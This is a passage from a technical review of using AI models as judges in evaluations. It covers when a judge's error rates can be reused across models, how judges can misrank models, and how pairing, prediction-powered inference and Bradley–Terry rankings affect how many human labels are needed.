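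A change in the mix of tasks a model solves is more troublesome. Suppose half of 1,000 tasks are easy and half are hard, and the judge passes 95% of right answers on the easy ones but only 75% on the hard ones. An old model solves 480 easy tasks and 160 hard ones, so the judge passes 576 of its 640 right answers, or 90%. A new model solves 480 easy tasks and 320 hard ones, so the judge passes 696 of its 800 right answers, or 87%. The judge treats both models identically on every task, but its overall sensitivity falls by three points because a larger share of the new model's right answers are on hard tasks.

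Li separates this task-mix effect from model-specific error, where the judge treats two models' outputs differently even though they answer the same task and are both right or both wrong. Old error rates mislead the evaluator in either case. Calibrating easy and hard tasks separately can deal with task mix, but it won't help if the judge reacts to how a particular model writes or works.

### A judge that ranks models backwards

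The mix of tasks alone can reverse a ranking of models. Dorner and colleagues prove this in Proposition 1 for a judge that answers yes-or-no questions itself and uses its answers as the answer key. They assume that every evaluated model is strictly better than the judge, meaning it correctly answers every question the judge gets right, and some others too.

Let *a* be the judge's own accuracy and *b* a model's true score. The model gets a pass whenever its answer matches the judge's, which happens in two ways:

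- The judge is right. The model is then right too, so the answers match. This covers a share *a* of the questions.
- The model is wrong. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, the judge then gives the same wrong answer. This covers a share 1 − *b*.

On all remaining questions the model is right and the judge is wrong, so the model gets a fail. Adding the two shares gives

judged score = *a* + (1 − *b*).

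Each extra point of true score therefore lowers the judged score by one point. If the judge is right on 80% of questions, models with true scores of 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% get judged scores of 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%.

For each question, the judge here passes the same answer whichever model gives it, so it doesn't favour any model. The ranking reverses because the better models' extra correct answers are on exactly the questions where the judge's key is wrong. An evaluator could fix this by calibrating the judge on each question separately, but she would need to know which questions it gets wrong, which amounts to already having the true answer key.

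Real models are not strictly better than one another, so Dorner and colleagues created a series of fictitious models that were, by changing wrong answers to right ones in Claude Sonnet's MMLU results. Judging these models by GPT-4's answers, which were right 84% of the time, put them badly out of order. The ranking errors were smaller with real models, but still large. Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, put the ten best models out of order without fully reversing their ranking.

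In another of their experiments, a much less accurate judge did better, preserving the MMLU ranking almost perfectly. It gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. On four-option questions, such a judge accepts 60% of right answers and about 13% of wrong ones, whichever model gave them. A model that is 90% accurate then scores about 55%, and one that is 80% accurate scores about 51%. Both scores are far too low but in the right order, and one calibration set would correct both.

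### Shared mistakes

How closely real judges resemble the harmful case depends on how often they make the same mistakes as the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them.

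Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. Each judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself and underrate stronger ones. A judge marks a wrong answer correct when it made the same mistake, and it marks a right answer wrong when its own answer was wrong. Weak models gain more from the first kind of error than they lose from the second, while strong models lose more than they gain. The judges often overrated models from their own company the most.

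An invented example shows how this affects the error rates. The judge answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge and the weaker model are both wrong on 100 questions, and the judge and the stronger model are both wrong on 60. In each pair, when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 70% | 92% |
| Right answers that the judge passes | 650 of 700 | 830 of 920 |
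| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 60 of 300 | 36 of 80 |
| Judged score | 71.0% | 86.6% |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 55% |

Specificity drops by 25 points because most of the stronger model's few mistakes fall on questions the judge also gets wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that evaluators should calibrate each pair of judge and model with ground-truth data, which would eliminate the expected saving from reusing a calibration across models.

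The experiment covers only judges that grade by answering the questions themselves. The error rates of a judge that reads a model's work could vary less from model to model, or could vary for different reasons.

### What a mismatch costs

Suppose an evaluator has measured sensitivity *p* and specificity *q* on an old model. On a new model with true score *b*, the rates are really *p*′ and *q*′. The new model's pass rate then differs from what the old rates predict by

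δ = *b*(*p*′ − *p*) + (1 − *b*)(*q* − *q*′).

The judge actually passes a share *J* × *b* + (1 − *q*) + δ of the outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts 1 − *q* and divides by *J*, which leaves

corrected score = *b* + δ/*J*.

If the old model's score is known, the comparison between the two models is also wrong by δ/*J*. The usual confidence interval doesn't include this error.

Suppose a new model is slightly better than the 90% model in the running example, at 92%, but its right answers look unfamiliar and the judge passes only 85% of them. Its pass rate is

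0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.79,

and the reused correction gives

(0.79 − 0.1)/0.8 = 86.25%.

Here δ is −4.6 points, and dividing it by 0.8 gives −5.75, so the evaluator would conclude that the new model is 3.75 points worse than the old one when it is two points better.

Raw verdicts also get the order wrong, at 82% for the old model and 79% for the new one. Their error in the comparison is

δ − (1 − *J*) × (true gap),

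or −5 points here. The second term is the shrinkage that any imperfect judge causes, and the correction removes it. In exchange, the correction enlarges δ. This is a good trade when two models are far apart and the judge treats them alike. When they are close, there is little shrinkage to remove, and the correction mostly magnifies the mismatch.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proves that PPI can stay unbiased with labels from a different model only if the weight on the verdicts is 1/*J*, which turns the estimator into the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI with fresh labels avoids the problem of dividing by a small *J*, because its weight shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse.

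### Two small models on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested reuse on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, two small open models with similar scores on MMLU-Pro. Qwen was the existing model, with labels from the answer key for a third of the questions, and Gemma 3 was the new model, with no labels. The two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

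The last four columns give Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points. Tuned PPI used the same number of labels as the reused correction, but split them between the two models.

| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma 3 | *J* on Qwen | True lead | Raw verdicts | Reused correction | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
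| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

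The reused correction is further from the truth than the raw verdicts in all eight rows. In biology, it also puts the wrong model ahead with high confidence. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval for Gemma 3's lead runs from −49 to −19 points, although Gemma 3 was ahead.

The biology result comes mostly from differences in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct outputs but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, was about as uneven, at 98% and 75%. It belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, so a judge's bias towards its own model family can't explain this case.

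Tuned PPI came closer to the truth than the reused correction in seven of the eight rows, but it exaggerated Gemma 3's lead in biology by about nine or ten points. The experiment used one pair of models and some very weak judges, so it shows how badly reuse can fail but not how often it does. Fiedler also doesn't separate task mix from model-specific error.

### Thirty-five coding agents

Li's study of version upgrades is larger and does make that separation. Its main dataset contains 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in software projects and tests determine whether each fix works. All 35 used the same simple agent software, mostly with different models. Before looking at any verdicts, Li chose 250 problems and 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

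Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged every fix by reading the problem description and the changed code, without running anything. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

To test for model-specific error, Li compared fixes that addressed the same problem and had the same test result, shuffling which agent was credited with each. If a judge's errors depended only on the problem and the test result, shuffling would make no systematic difference, but it did for all three judges. GPT-6 Sol, for example, passed 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's. Differences in task mix and small numbers of failures widen that range, but the shuffling test holds the tasks fixed.

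Li tested three judges on 20 version pairs and found differential error in 32 of the 60 comparisons that was statistically detectable after adjusting for the number of tests. In simulations of judges that treated all agents alike on each task, only about 1% of comparisons met the same standard. The model-specific part of the differential error averaged 6.4 points, and the task-mix part averaged 3.5.

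Li then corrected each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version. This raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points with raw verdicts to 19.5 points, and it did worse than raw verdicts in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The judges' median *J* on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied any mismatch by roughly three to five.

A low *J* would make corrected scores less accurate even without differential error, because the correction also magnifies sampling noise. Li checked this with the simulated judges and found that reuse increased their average error by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges, so noise explains only a small part of the result. The exact factor is uncertain because more than a third of the corrected scores fell outside the range from 0% to 100% and were cut off at those limits.

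Two other datasets showed an effect in the same direction but of very different sizes. AgentRewardBench has 1,106 attempts at web tasks by four agents, with expert labels and verdicts from 15 existing evaluators. On τ-bench, customer-service agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled airline and retail requests, and the final state of a database determined whether they had succeeded.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Average error, raw verdicts | Average error, reused correction |
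|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | Experts | 4.3 points | 6.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests | 3.8 points | 19.5 points |
| τ-bench, airline | Database state | About 7 points | 28 points |
| τ-bench, retail | Database state | About 11 points | 46 points |

How much reuse raises the error also depends on the judge. On the SWE-bench fixes that Claude Opus 5.5 did judge, reuse raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

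### Stronger agents' failures are harder to catch

On the same problems, the SWE-bench judges accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' leniency towards its failures averaged 0.82. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful fixes, but that increase was smaller, so *J* fell as capability rose.

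Li repeated the test with eight submissions that used different agent software, OpenHands, and found a correlation of 0.94. Both sets of agents worked on the same 250 problems, so the second result doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks. On AgentRewardBench, all 15 evaluators were more lenient towards the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four agents, and harsher on those of Llama 3.3, the weakest.

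This bias is the opposite of the one Kim and colleagues found. Judges that graded by answering the questions themselves underrated models stronger than they were, while judges that read code tended to overstate the gains from upgrades, by 2.8 points on average. A plausible reason is that a stronger agent's failed fix looks more like a working one. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard adjustment for capability without knowing which effect is stronger on her task.

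Persuasive explanations don't seem to be responsible, because the judges in the main experiment saw only the code. When Li added the agent's closing message in a separate randomised test, acceptance of failed fixes changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, with no detectable effect for any judge.

On τ-bench, Li traced one large error to a rule in the company policy. Claude succeeded on 71% of retail attempts and GPT-4o on 62% according to the benchmark's database check, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o almost 18 points ahead. The rule barred agents from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke it about seven times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o about once every two. The database check does not test for this rule, whereas GPT-6 Sol was instructed to judge whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third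 of its explanations for failing Claude's successful conversations, and in none of those for GPT-4o's. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the evaluator cares about the rule, but either way, error rates measured on GPT-4o's conversations did not apply to Claude's.

### How far to trust Li's results

Li is the sole author, and other researchers can't fully check the analysis because the research repository is private. Li set the plan before collecting the verdicts but recorded it in the same repository, so nobody else can confirm the date. The OpenHands test came after the main results were known.

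The SWE-bench labels are also imperfect, because tests sometimes accept a broken fix or reject a sound one. If they wrongly rejected more fixes from strong agents, judges that correctly passed those fixes would look too lenient. Li asked GPT-5.5 to review a sample without seeing the test results. It disagreed with the label on 23% of the failed fixes that most judges had passed, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. This is evidence against label errors explaining the apparent leniency, but it doesn't rule them out, since GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li has prepared a review by two people, but they have not yet supplied any labels.

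The judges' task was hard because they couldn't run the code or see the tests, and their low *J* accounts for much of the error caused by reusing their error rates. The results are strong evidence against reusing error rates for similar judges, but much weaker evidence about a judge that compares a short answer with a reference.

### Replies from defenders of reuse

Lee and colleagues stated that the correction requires constant error rates, so its defenders can treat these failures as violations of a known condition. That leaves open whether an evaluator can check or relax the condition and still need fewer ground-truth labels than they would without the judge.

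Fiedler recommends measuring *J* on each model first and sharing calibration only if the values are close. This check would have given clear warning in biology. In math, however, the 95% intervals for the difference in *J* included zero for both judges, yet the reused correction still showed Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats similar values of *J* as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration.

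A judge can have the same *J* on two models and still cause a large error in the corrected score. If the judge is harsher on the new model, its sensitivity might fall from 0.90 to 0.85 while its specificity rises from 0.90 to 0.95. *J* stays at 0.8, but correcting with the old rates gives a 92% model a score of 85.75%. An evaluator therefore has to compare both sensitivity and specificity across the models.

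When two models are close, checking whether the old error rates still apply can also take more labels than measuring the new model directly. In the running example, a 1.7-point fall in the judge's sensitivity would cancel the new model's two-point lead. Even if the evaluator knew everything about the old model exactly, she would need about 2,500 labels on the new one for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. She could detect the lead itself with about 1,400 labels and no judge.

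Some teams keep a fixed set of labelled outputs and have the judge grade it again at intervals. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proves that the verdicts on such a set can shift only if the judge itself changes. Regrading therefore doesn't test whether the judge can be reused on a new model, because that model's outputs are not in the set. The judge can look perfectly stable while making quite different errors on them.

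A more promising approach lets the judge's error rates depend on features of the output. Lee and colleagues suggested calibrating short and long answers separately. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed ANCHOR, which applies a judge's calibration to new models, conditional on observed features. Such methods work if, among outputs with the same features and true label, the judge's verdict does not depend on which model produced the output.

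That condition is weaker than constant error rates, but the evidence suggests it is still hard to meet. Task features alone would not have been enough on SWE-bench, where Li found more model-specific error than task-mix error. The features have to describe the model's work, and the evaluator has to think of them in advance. Few people would have listed "writes to the customer and uses a tool in the same turn" before seeing the τ-bench verdicts. Even an evaluator who had listed it would have found few comparable cases among labeled GPT-4o conversations, because most of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations contained no such turns, while all of Claude's conversations did.

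Unlabelled outputs can't show whether the chosen features are sufficient. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a similar result for judges that report probabilities and are applied to a new type of task. Two new tasks can look identical in everything except the labels and yet require different calibrations, so no method can guarantee good calibration on both without labels or further assumptions. The same logic applies when a judge evaluates a new model. They also found that a simple recalibration fitted to only 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of 9%, compared with 34% for one carried over from another task, although the two used slightly different formulas.

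### When reuse would be safe

Reusing labels across models helps if differences in the judge's error rates add less error than having few labels per model. With 50 labels on a model with 90% accuracy, tuned PPI has a standard error of about 3.3 points in the running example. A shared pool of 1,000 labels has a standard error of 1.2 points, plus whatever error the mismatch adds. The pool is better if the typical mismatch error, δ/*J*, is below about 3.1 points. If specificity is constant, the judge's sensitivity on a typical model must be within roughly 2.8 points of the pool's average. On Fiedler's biology questions, the judge's sensitivity on each of the two models was about 12 points from their average, compared with two or three points in math.

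A very accurate judge would meet this standard automatically. If its sensitivity and specificity are at least 98% on every model, δ can't exceed two points and *J* is at least 0.96, so reuse adds an error of at most 2.1 points. If the minimum is 90% instead, the error could reach 12.5 points. Judges with reference answers, or test suites that never fail a correct program, are the most likely to come close to the 98% minimum, but evaluators would still have to confirm that on strong models.

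Researchers could test this on benchmarks with answer keys, where labels cost almost nothing. They could run one judge on 1,000 outputs from each of 50 models, then correct each model's score using only labels from models released earlier. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch found for short texts, the 50,000 verdicts would cost between about $20 and $200. The same data would show whether conditioning on features reduces the errors, and which features matter.

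Testing this on expert-graded work would cost far more. If a model is right 90% of the time, experts would have to label about 1,000 random outputs to find even 100 wrong ones for estimating the judge's specificity. At GDPval's rates, that comes to $86,000 per model, and testing whether the estimate can be reused across models requires several models.

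## Whether comparing and ranking models needs fewer labels

An evaluator choosing between two models needs only the difference between their true scores. Subtracting one model's verdicts from the other's cancels some of an AI judge's errors, which seems to make comparison an easier task for the judge. Much of the noise in the labels also cancels, even when the evaluator uses no judge.

### Labelling both models on the same items

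Suppose experts label both models' outputs on the same *n* items. For each item, let *d* be the new model's label minus the old model's: +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 if they get the same result. The average of *d* estimates the gap between the models. If both models' labels have the same variance,

variance = 2 Var(*s*)(1 − *r*)/*n*,

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' labels across items. With separate items for each model, *r* is zero.

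If both true scores are near 90% and *r* is 0.6, the models get the same result on about 93% of items. An unusually easy sample then raises both scores and barely affects the difference between them. The variance of the difference falls from 0.18/*n* to 0.072/*n*, so testing both models on the same items reduces it as much as collecting 2.5 times as many labels would.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Li found a median of 0.61 for successive versions of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, and 0.46 for the web agents in AgentRewardBench.

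### What the judge adds

For tuned PPI with unlimited verdicts, τ − 1 is the variance in the verdicts that comes from the labels (the signal) divided by the variance that comes from the judge's errors (the noise). For a single score in the running example, the signal is *J*² × Var(*s*), or 0.64 × 0.09, and the noise is 0.09. The ratio is 0.64, so τ is again 1.64.

Subtracting one model's verdicts from the other's changes both parts. It multiplies the signal by 2(1 − *r*) and the noise by 2(1 − *r*ₑ), where *r*ₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two models' outputs. Li therefore obtains

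τ for a difference − 1 = (τ for a single score − 1) × (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*ₑ).

The result assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, and that each verdict depends only on whether the output being judged is correct. It also assumes that the two models' labels are equally variable and that the judge is equally noisy on both.

With *r* = 0.6 and *r*ₑ = 0, the ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.256, so τ is 1.26. The judge saves 39% of the labels for a single score but only 20% for a comparison. The next table shows how many labels each model needs for a standard error of 1.5 points in the difference.

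| | Labels alone | Labels and unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items for each model | 800 | 488 |
| Same items for both models | 320 | 255 |

Sharing items saves 480 labels per model, and the judge then saves another 65.

The judge saves more labels if its errors on the two models' outputs are correlated. Some tasks may be hard to judge whichever model did them, and errors that affect both models equally cancel when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. With *r*ₑ = 0.6, τ returns to 1.64, and with *r*ₑ = 0.8 it is 2.28. A judge can therefore save more labels on a comparison than on a single score, but only if its errors are more strongly correlated than the models' results. On AgentRewardBench, the median correlation between errors was only 0.22.

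### Auditing upgrades of coding agents

Li measured the saving by simulating audits of 20 pairs of successive coding agents. Each audit drew a random sample from a pool of 250 tasks and used the test results as labels for both versions. With 80 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between versions averaged 14.9 points wide with labels alone, 14.2 with tuned PPI, and 19.8 with untuned PPI.

The judge narrowed the interval by about 5%. When the pool is much larger than the sample, this means about 9% fewer labels would give the same precision. On AgentRewardBench, tuned PPI narrowed the interval by 13%, equivalent to needing about 24% fewer labels.

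| Dataset | τ for a single score | τ for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| τ-bench, airline | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| τ-bench, retail | 1.16 | 1.07 |

In every row, the judge helps less with the difference than with a single score. However, the saving on SWE-bench is small mostly because the judges couldn't run the code and so were already poor at scoring single agents, rather than because of pairing. Averaging three judges' verdicts raised τ for a difference from 1.08 to about 1.15.

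Judges also seem to be worse on the only tasks that affect a comparison between two agents, those where the agents get different results. On AgentRewardBench, the judges' Youden's index was 0.55 on these tasks and 0.67 on the rest. Some of this gap could come from wrong labels, which are more likely where two agents appear to differ.

Li tried to narrow the interval on SWE-bench by having experts label more of the tasks on which the judge's two verdicts differed. The average interval was 15.0 points wide, slightly wider than with random labelling and no judge. The verdicts were apparently too unreliable to show where the real differences were.

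The size of the task pool matters as well. Suppose two versions get different results on a quarter of tasks, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. The judge has a correlation of 0.46 with the differences, the AgentRewardBench median. Li calculates these requirements:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Labelled tasks without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| The gap on a fixed pool of 300 tasks | 217 | 202 |
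| The gap on a fixed pool of 500 tasks | 305 | 276 |
| The gap on future tasks of the same kind | 778 | 613 |

On the smaller pool, the experts have to label most of the tasks, so few are left for the judge. If the evaluator cares about future tasks, the judge saves more expert labels, but neither pool contains enough tasks.

### From votes to strengths

Evaluators comparing many models often collect side-by-side votes instead of grading each output. Each vote already compares two models, so the adjustment for *r* and *r*ₑ doesn't apply. The saving in labels depends on the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the votes.

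The simplest summary is a win rate, the share of votes that model A wins against model B. An evaluator can debias it like any other average. For example, the judge might prefer A in 60% of a large set of comparisons. If people prefer A five percentage points less often than the judge does on the comparisons where both have voted, the corrected win rate is 55%.

With ten models there are 45 win rates, and the Bradley–Terry model summarises them with one strength β per model. It sets

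probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

A gap of 0.2 in strength corresponds to a win rate of 55%, and a gap of 1.1 to one of 75%. A's predicted odds of beating C are its odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, A is therefore predicted to beat C nine times in ten. To fit the strengths, the evaluator adjusts them until each model's predicted number of wins matches its actual number.

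Debiasing changes the win counts that the models' strengths must match. The evaluator starts with the wins that the judge awards over many comparisons, then adds the average gap between human votes and the judge's verdicts on the comparisons that have both. Boyeau and colleagues used a tuned version of this method to rank the 20 chatbots in their Chatbot Arena experiment.

Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength, which can't describe every pattern of preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three get the same strength, and Bradley–Terry wrongly predicts even odds in every match. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) warns that such cycles can bias Bradley–Terry rankings. Its method can estimate each model's average win rate against all the others, which has a clear meaning whether or not the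 preferences form a cycle.

Debiasing can also create a cycle in the rankings where none exists. Dorner and colleagues show that the best weights on the verdicts for comparing A with B may differ from the best weights for comparing A with C. An evaluator who tunes each comparison separately can then get different scores for the same model. Suppose A's labels average 90.0% and, judging by the verdicts, the sample was one point too hard. With a weight of 0.5 in the comparison with B, A scores 90.5%. With a weight of 0.2 in the comparison with C, it scores 90.2%. If B scores 90.4% and C scores 90.3% in every comparison, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

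Fitting one score or strength per model rules this out, at the cost of some precision in individual comparisons.

### Which positions the data allow

Fitted strengths always rank the models, even if a few more votes could easily change the order. A model's rank set lists the positions consistent with the data. In 2024, Chatzi and colleagues used PPI to build such sets.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, construct them in two steps. They first calculate an interval for the difference in strength between each pair of models, making the intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true differences with, say, 95% probability. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if each interval were only 95% likely to be right on its own, about two would be wrong on average.

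They then count the differences whose interval excludes zero. If three of the ten models are clearly stronger than a given model and five are clearly weaker, it must be fourth or fifth. In general,

best possible position = 1 + number of clearly stronger models

worst possible position = number of models − number of clearly weaker models.

Rank sets can be very wide. When Sargent and colleagues looked at the maths leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in October 2026, the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29, and the rank sets of the top five models contained 27 positions on average.

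### Choosing which models people compare

Sites like Arena show some pairs of models more often than others. They may favour close rivals or new models, depending on the votes so far. Sargent and colleagues designed PP-Rank for votes collected this way. It divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would show that pair, much as active inference does with labelled outputs. It can also give the verdicts a different weight for each pair of models, but it can't produce a cycle because it fits only one strength per model.

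The test of PP-Rank used about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from ten models and scores from ten AI judges, which were averaged into one verdict. Each simulated leaderboard had 10,000 votes, 90% of them comparing models in the current top five, and another 30,000 prompts with AI verdicts but no votes.

| | Votes alone | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the strengths | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
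| Average width of the interval for a strength | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Average width of a rank set | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Simulations with the whole ranking right | 29% | 36% |

The reduction in squared error corresponds to a τ of about 1.56, or 36% fewer votes. Without the adjustment for selection, tuned PPI produced 90% intervals that, for at least one of the 45 pairs, almost never contained the true difference.

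Another test measured how often the best model could be identified with confidence. This happened in 38% of simulations with votes on random pairs and 52% with votes on pairs chosen for that purpose. Adding the judge raised the figure to 74%.

These results probably overstate the gain with real voters. The votes came from a reward model, a model trained to score answers as people would. Given the same two answers, it always prefers the same one, so the experiment leaves out the disagreement between voters that limits how many labels any judge can save. With real Chatbot Arena votes, Boyeau and colleagues found a τ of only 1.20 to 1.25.

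Sargent and colleagues also prove that people need to keep voting on a pair of models if the judge is imperfect. If the chance of showing the pair falls towards zero as the total number of votes *T* grows, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. Suppose a pair gets 100 of the first 10,000 votes but only 1,000 of the first million. The standard error of its win rate falls from 5 percentage points to 1.6, but it would have fallen to 0.5 if the pair had kept its 1% share of the votes.

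The theorem covers the case where voters split in the same proportion, such as 60 to 40, on every prompt. A judge that sees only the prompt then has no information about an individual vote, so this is the hardest case for the judge. The conclusion should still hold more widely, because measuring the judge's average error requires votes. Under the theorem, the estimate can also keep improving, but more slowly.

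A good judge lets the site show expensive models less often. In a simulation with four models priced between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank matched the precision of using votes alone at a lower cost of running the models. The saving was 53% when predictions exactly matched the true preference probabilities, 41% when their correlation with those probabilities was 0.95, and 14% when it was 0.71. The number of votes stayed the same, so the method saved no human labels.

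### Why verdicts alone can't reveal their own bias

Judges are known to like long or well-formatted answers. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that an evaluator who is ranking individual answers can't correct for length by adding a length effect to the Bradley–Terry model, estimating it from the judge's verdicts without human votes, and subtracting it.

Their model gives each answer a true quality θ and a length *x*. The judge's preference for answer A over answer B depends on

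(θ_A − θ_B) + *c* × (*x*_A − *x*_B),

where *c* is the judge's bias towards length. Adding any number to *c* and subtracting the same number times *x* from every θ leaves this expression unchanged. If a long answer keeps beating a short one, it may be better, or the judge may like length, and both explanations fit every possible verdict equally well.

Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing the assumed bias did not change how well the model fitted the data, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. However, the evaluator can measure a preference for the answer shown first by showing the same two answers in both orders.

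Software will still report an estimate of the length bias, because the analyst's starting assumptions determine what the data can't. The usual assumption is that quality and length are unrelated. In test sets built to meet this assumption, the correction helped considerably with cheap judges. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, it raised the share of the five best answers found from 50% to 82%. But on the existing datasets SummEval and Nectar, the correction made the results worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between quality and length, which makes the method subtract real quality along with the bias.

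They suggest two remedies. The evaluator can show the judge the same content at two lengths, so that any difference in its preferences must come from length, or use a small set of trusted labels to test whether the correction improves the ranking.

The proof covers answers of a fixed length, but a model on a leaderboard writes both long and short ones. An evaluator could use that variation to estimate the length bias, but only by assuming that a model's long answers are no better than its short ones. When all of a model's outputs share a trait, the problem is the same as in the proof. For example, in every τ-bench conversation, Claude wrote to the customer while using a tool. An evaluator could not have told from the verdicts alone whether GPT-6 Sol was marking Claude down for poor service or just for this habit.

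### When the judge's ranking needs no correction

Dorner and colleagues point out that enough raw verdicts will rank models correctly if the judge's bias is the same for every model. Enough verdicts will also give the right order if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and *J* is above zero, because every gap between models then shrinks by the same factor.

Labels are then unnecessary, and the only limit is the number of verdicts. Li shows that *N* pairs of verdicts are equivalent to *N* × ρ² labelled pairs, where ρ is the correlation between differences in verdicts and differences in labels. In the running example with *r* = 0.6, ρ² is about 0.2, so verdicts on 20,000 shared items are equivalent to about 4,100 labelled pairs. With the median correlation on SWE-bench, 250 pairs of verdicts would be equivalent to about 11 labelled pairs.

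A judge that treats both models alike on each task can still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a new model solves 40 tasks that the old one failed and fails 30 that the old one solved, so it is ahead by 10. If *J* is 0.5 on the tasks it gained and 0.8 on those it lost, the judge will on average report 20 gains and 24 losses, which puts the old model ahead.

In practice, judges seem to get the broad order right but are less reliable on close calls. On SWE-bench, the judges' rankings of all 35 agents had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the rankings from tests. But when three judges each scored 20 pairs of successive versions, they put the wrong version ahead in 11 of the 60 cases. Li found that judges with the same error rates for every agent would do about as badly on gaps this small, so these reversals alone aren't evidence that error rates differ between agents. False confidence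 is the greater danger. In eight of the 33 cases where the tests couldn't establish a difference, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement.

A commercial example gives more support for correcting the verdicts with a few labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes ranking three versions of a search system with 100 human labels and 8,400 AI verdicts. The raw verdicts couldn't separate the versions, but the corrected ranking matched the result of a live test on customers. Divekar, who works at Amazon, attributes the raw verdicts' failure to a bias that inflated all three scores similarly. An equal bias would have left the gaps between the scores intact, so the judge probably also compressed those gaps. This single success is weak evidence, because a random guess would order three versions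 correctly one time in six.

An evaluator knows which of two models the judge scores higher, but to check whether that order is right, she has to measure the true gap between them, which is the comparison she wanted to avoid. The check therefore saves labels only if its result carries over to other models.

The 50-model experiment that would test reused error rates could also settle this, if all the models answered the same items and researchers published every label and verdict. Anyone could then calculate *r* and *r*ₑ for each of the 1,225 pairs and check whether the judge reversed the pair's order. If nearly all reversals were between models less than, say, three points apart, evaluators could rank most models with verdicts alone and use expert labels only for the close pairs.

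## Whether trustworthy labels can be had for the strongest models

Every method discussed so far assumes that the ground-truth labels are correct. An AI judge, a debiasing formula or a better sampling plan can reduce the number of labels an evaluator needs, but none can correct a wrong label. The assumption is less safe for strong models, because their mistakes are rare, which means large samples are needed, and subtle enough that experts can miss them.

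### Rare mistakes take more labels to measure

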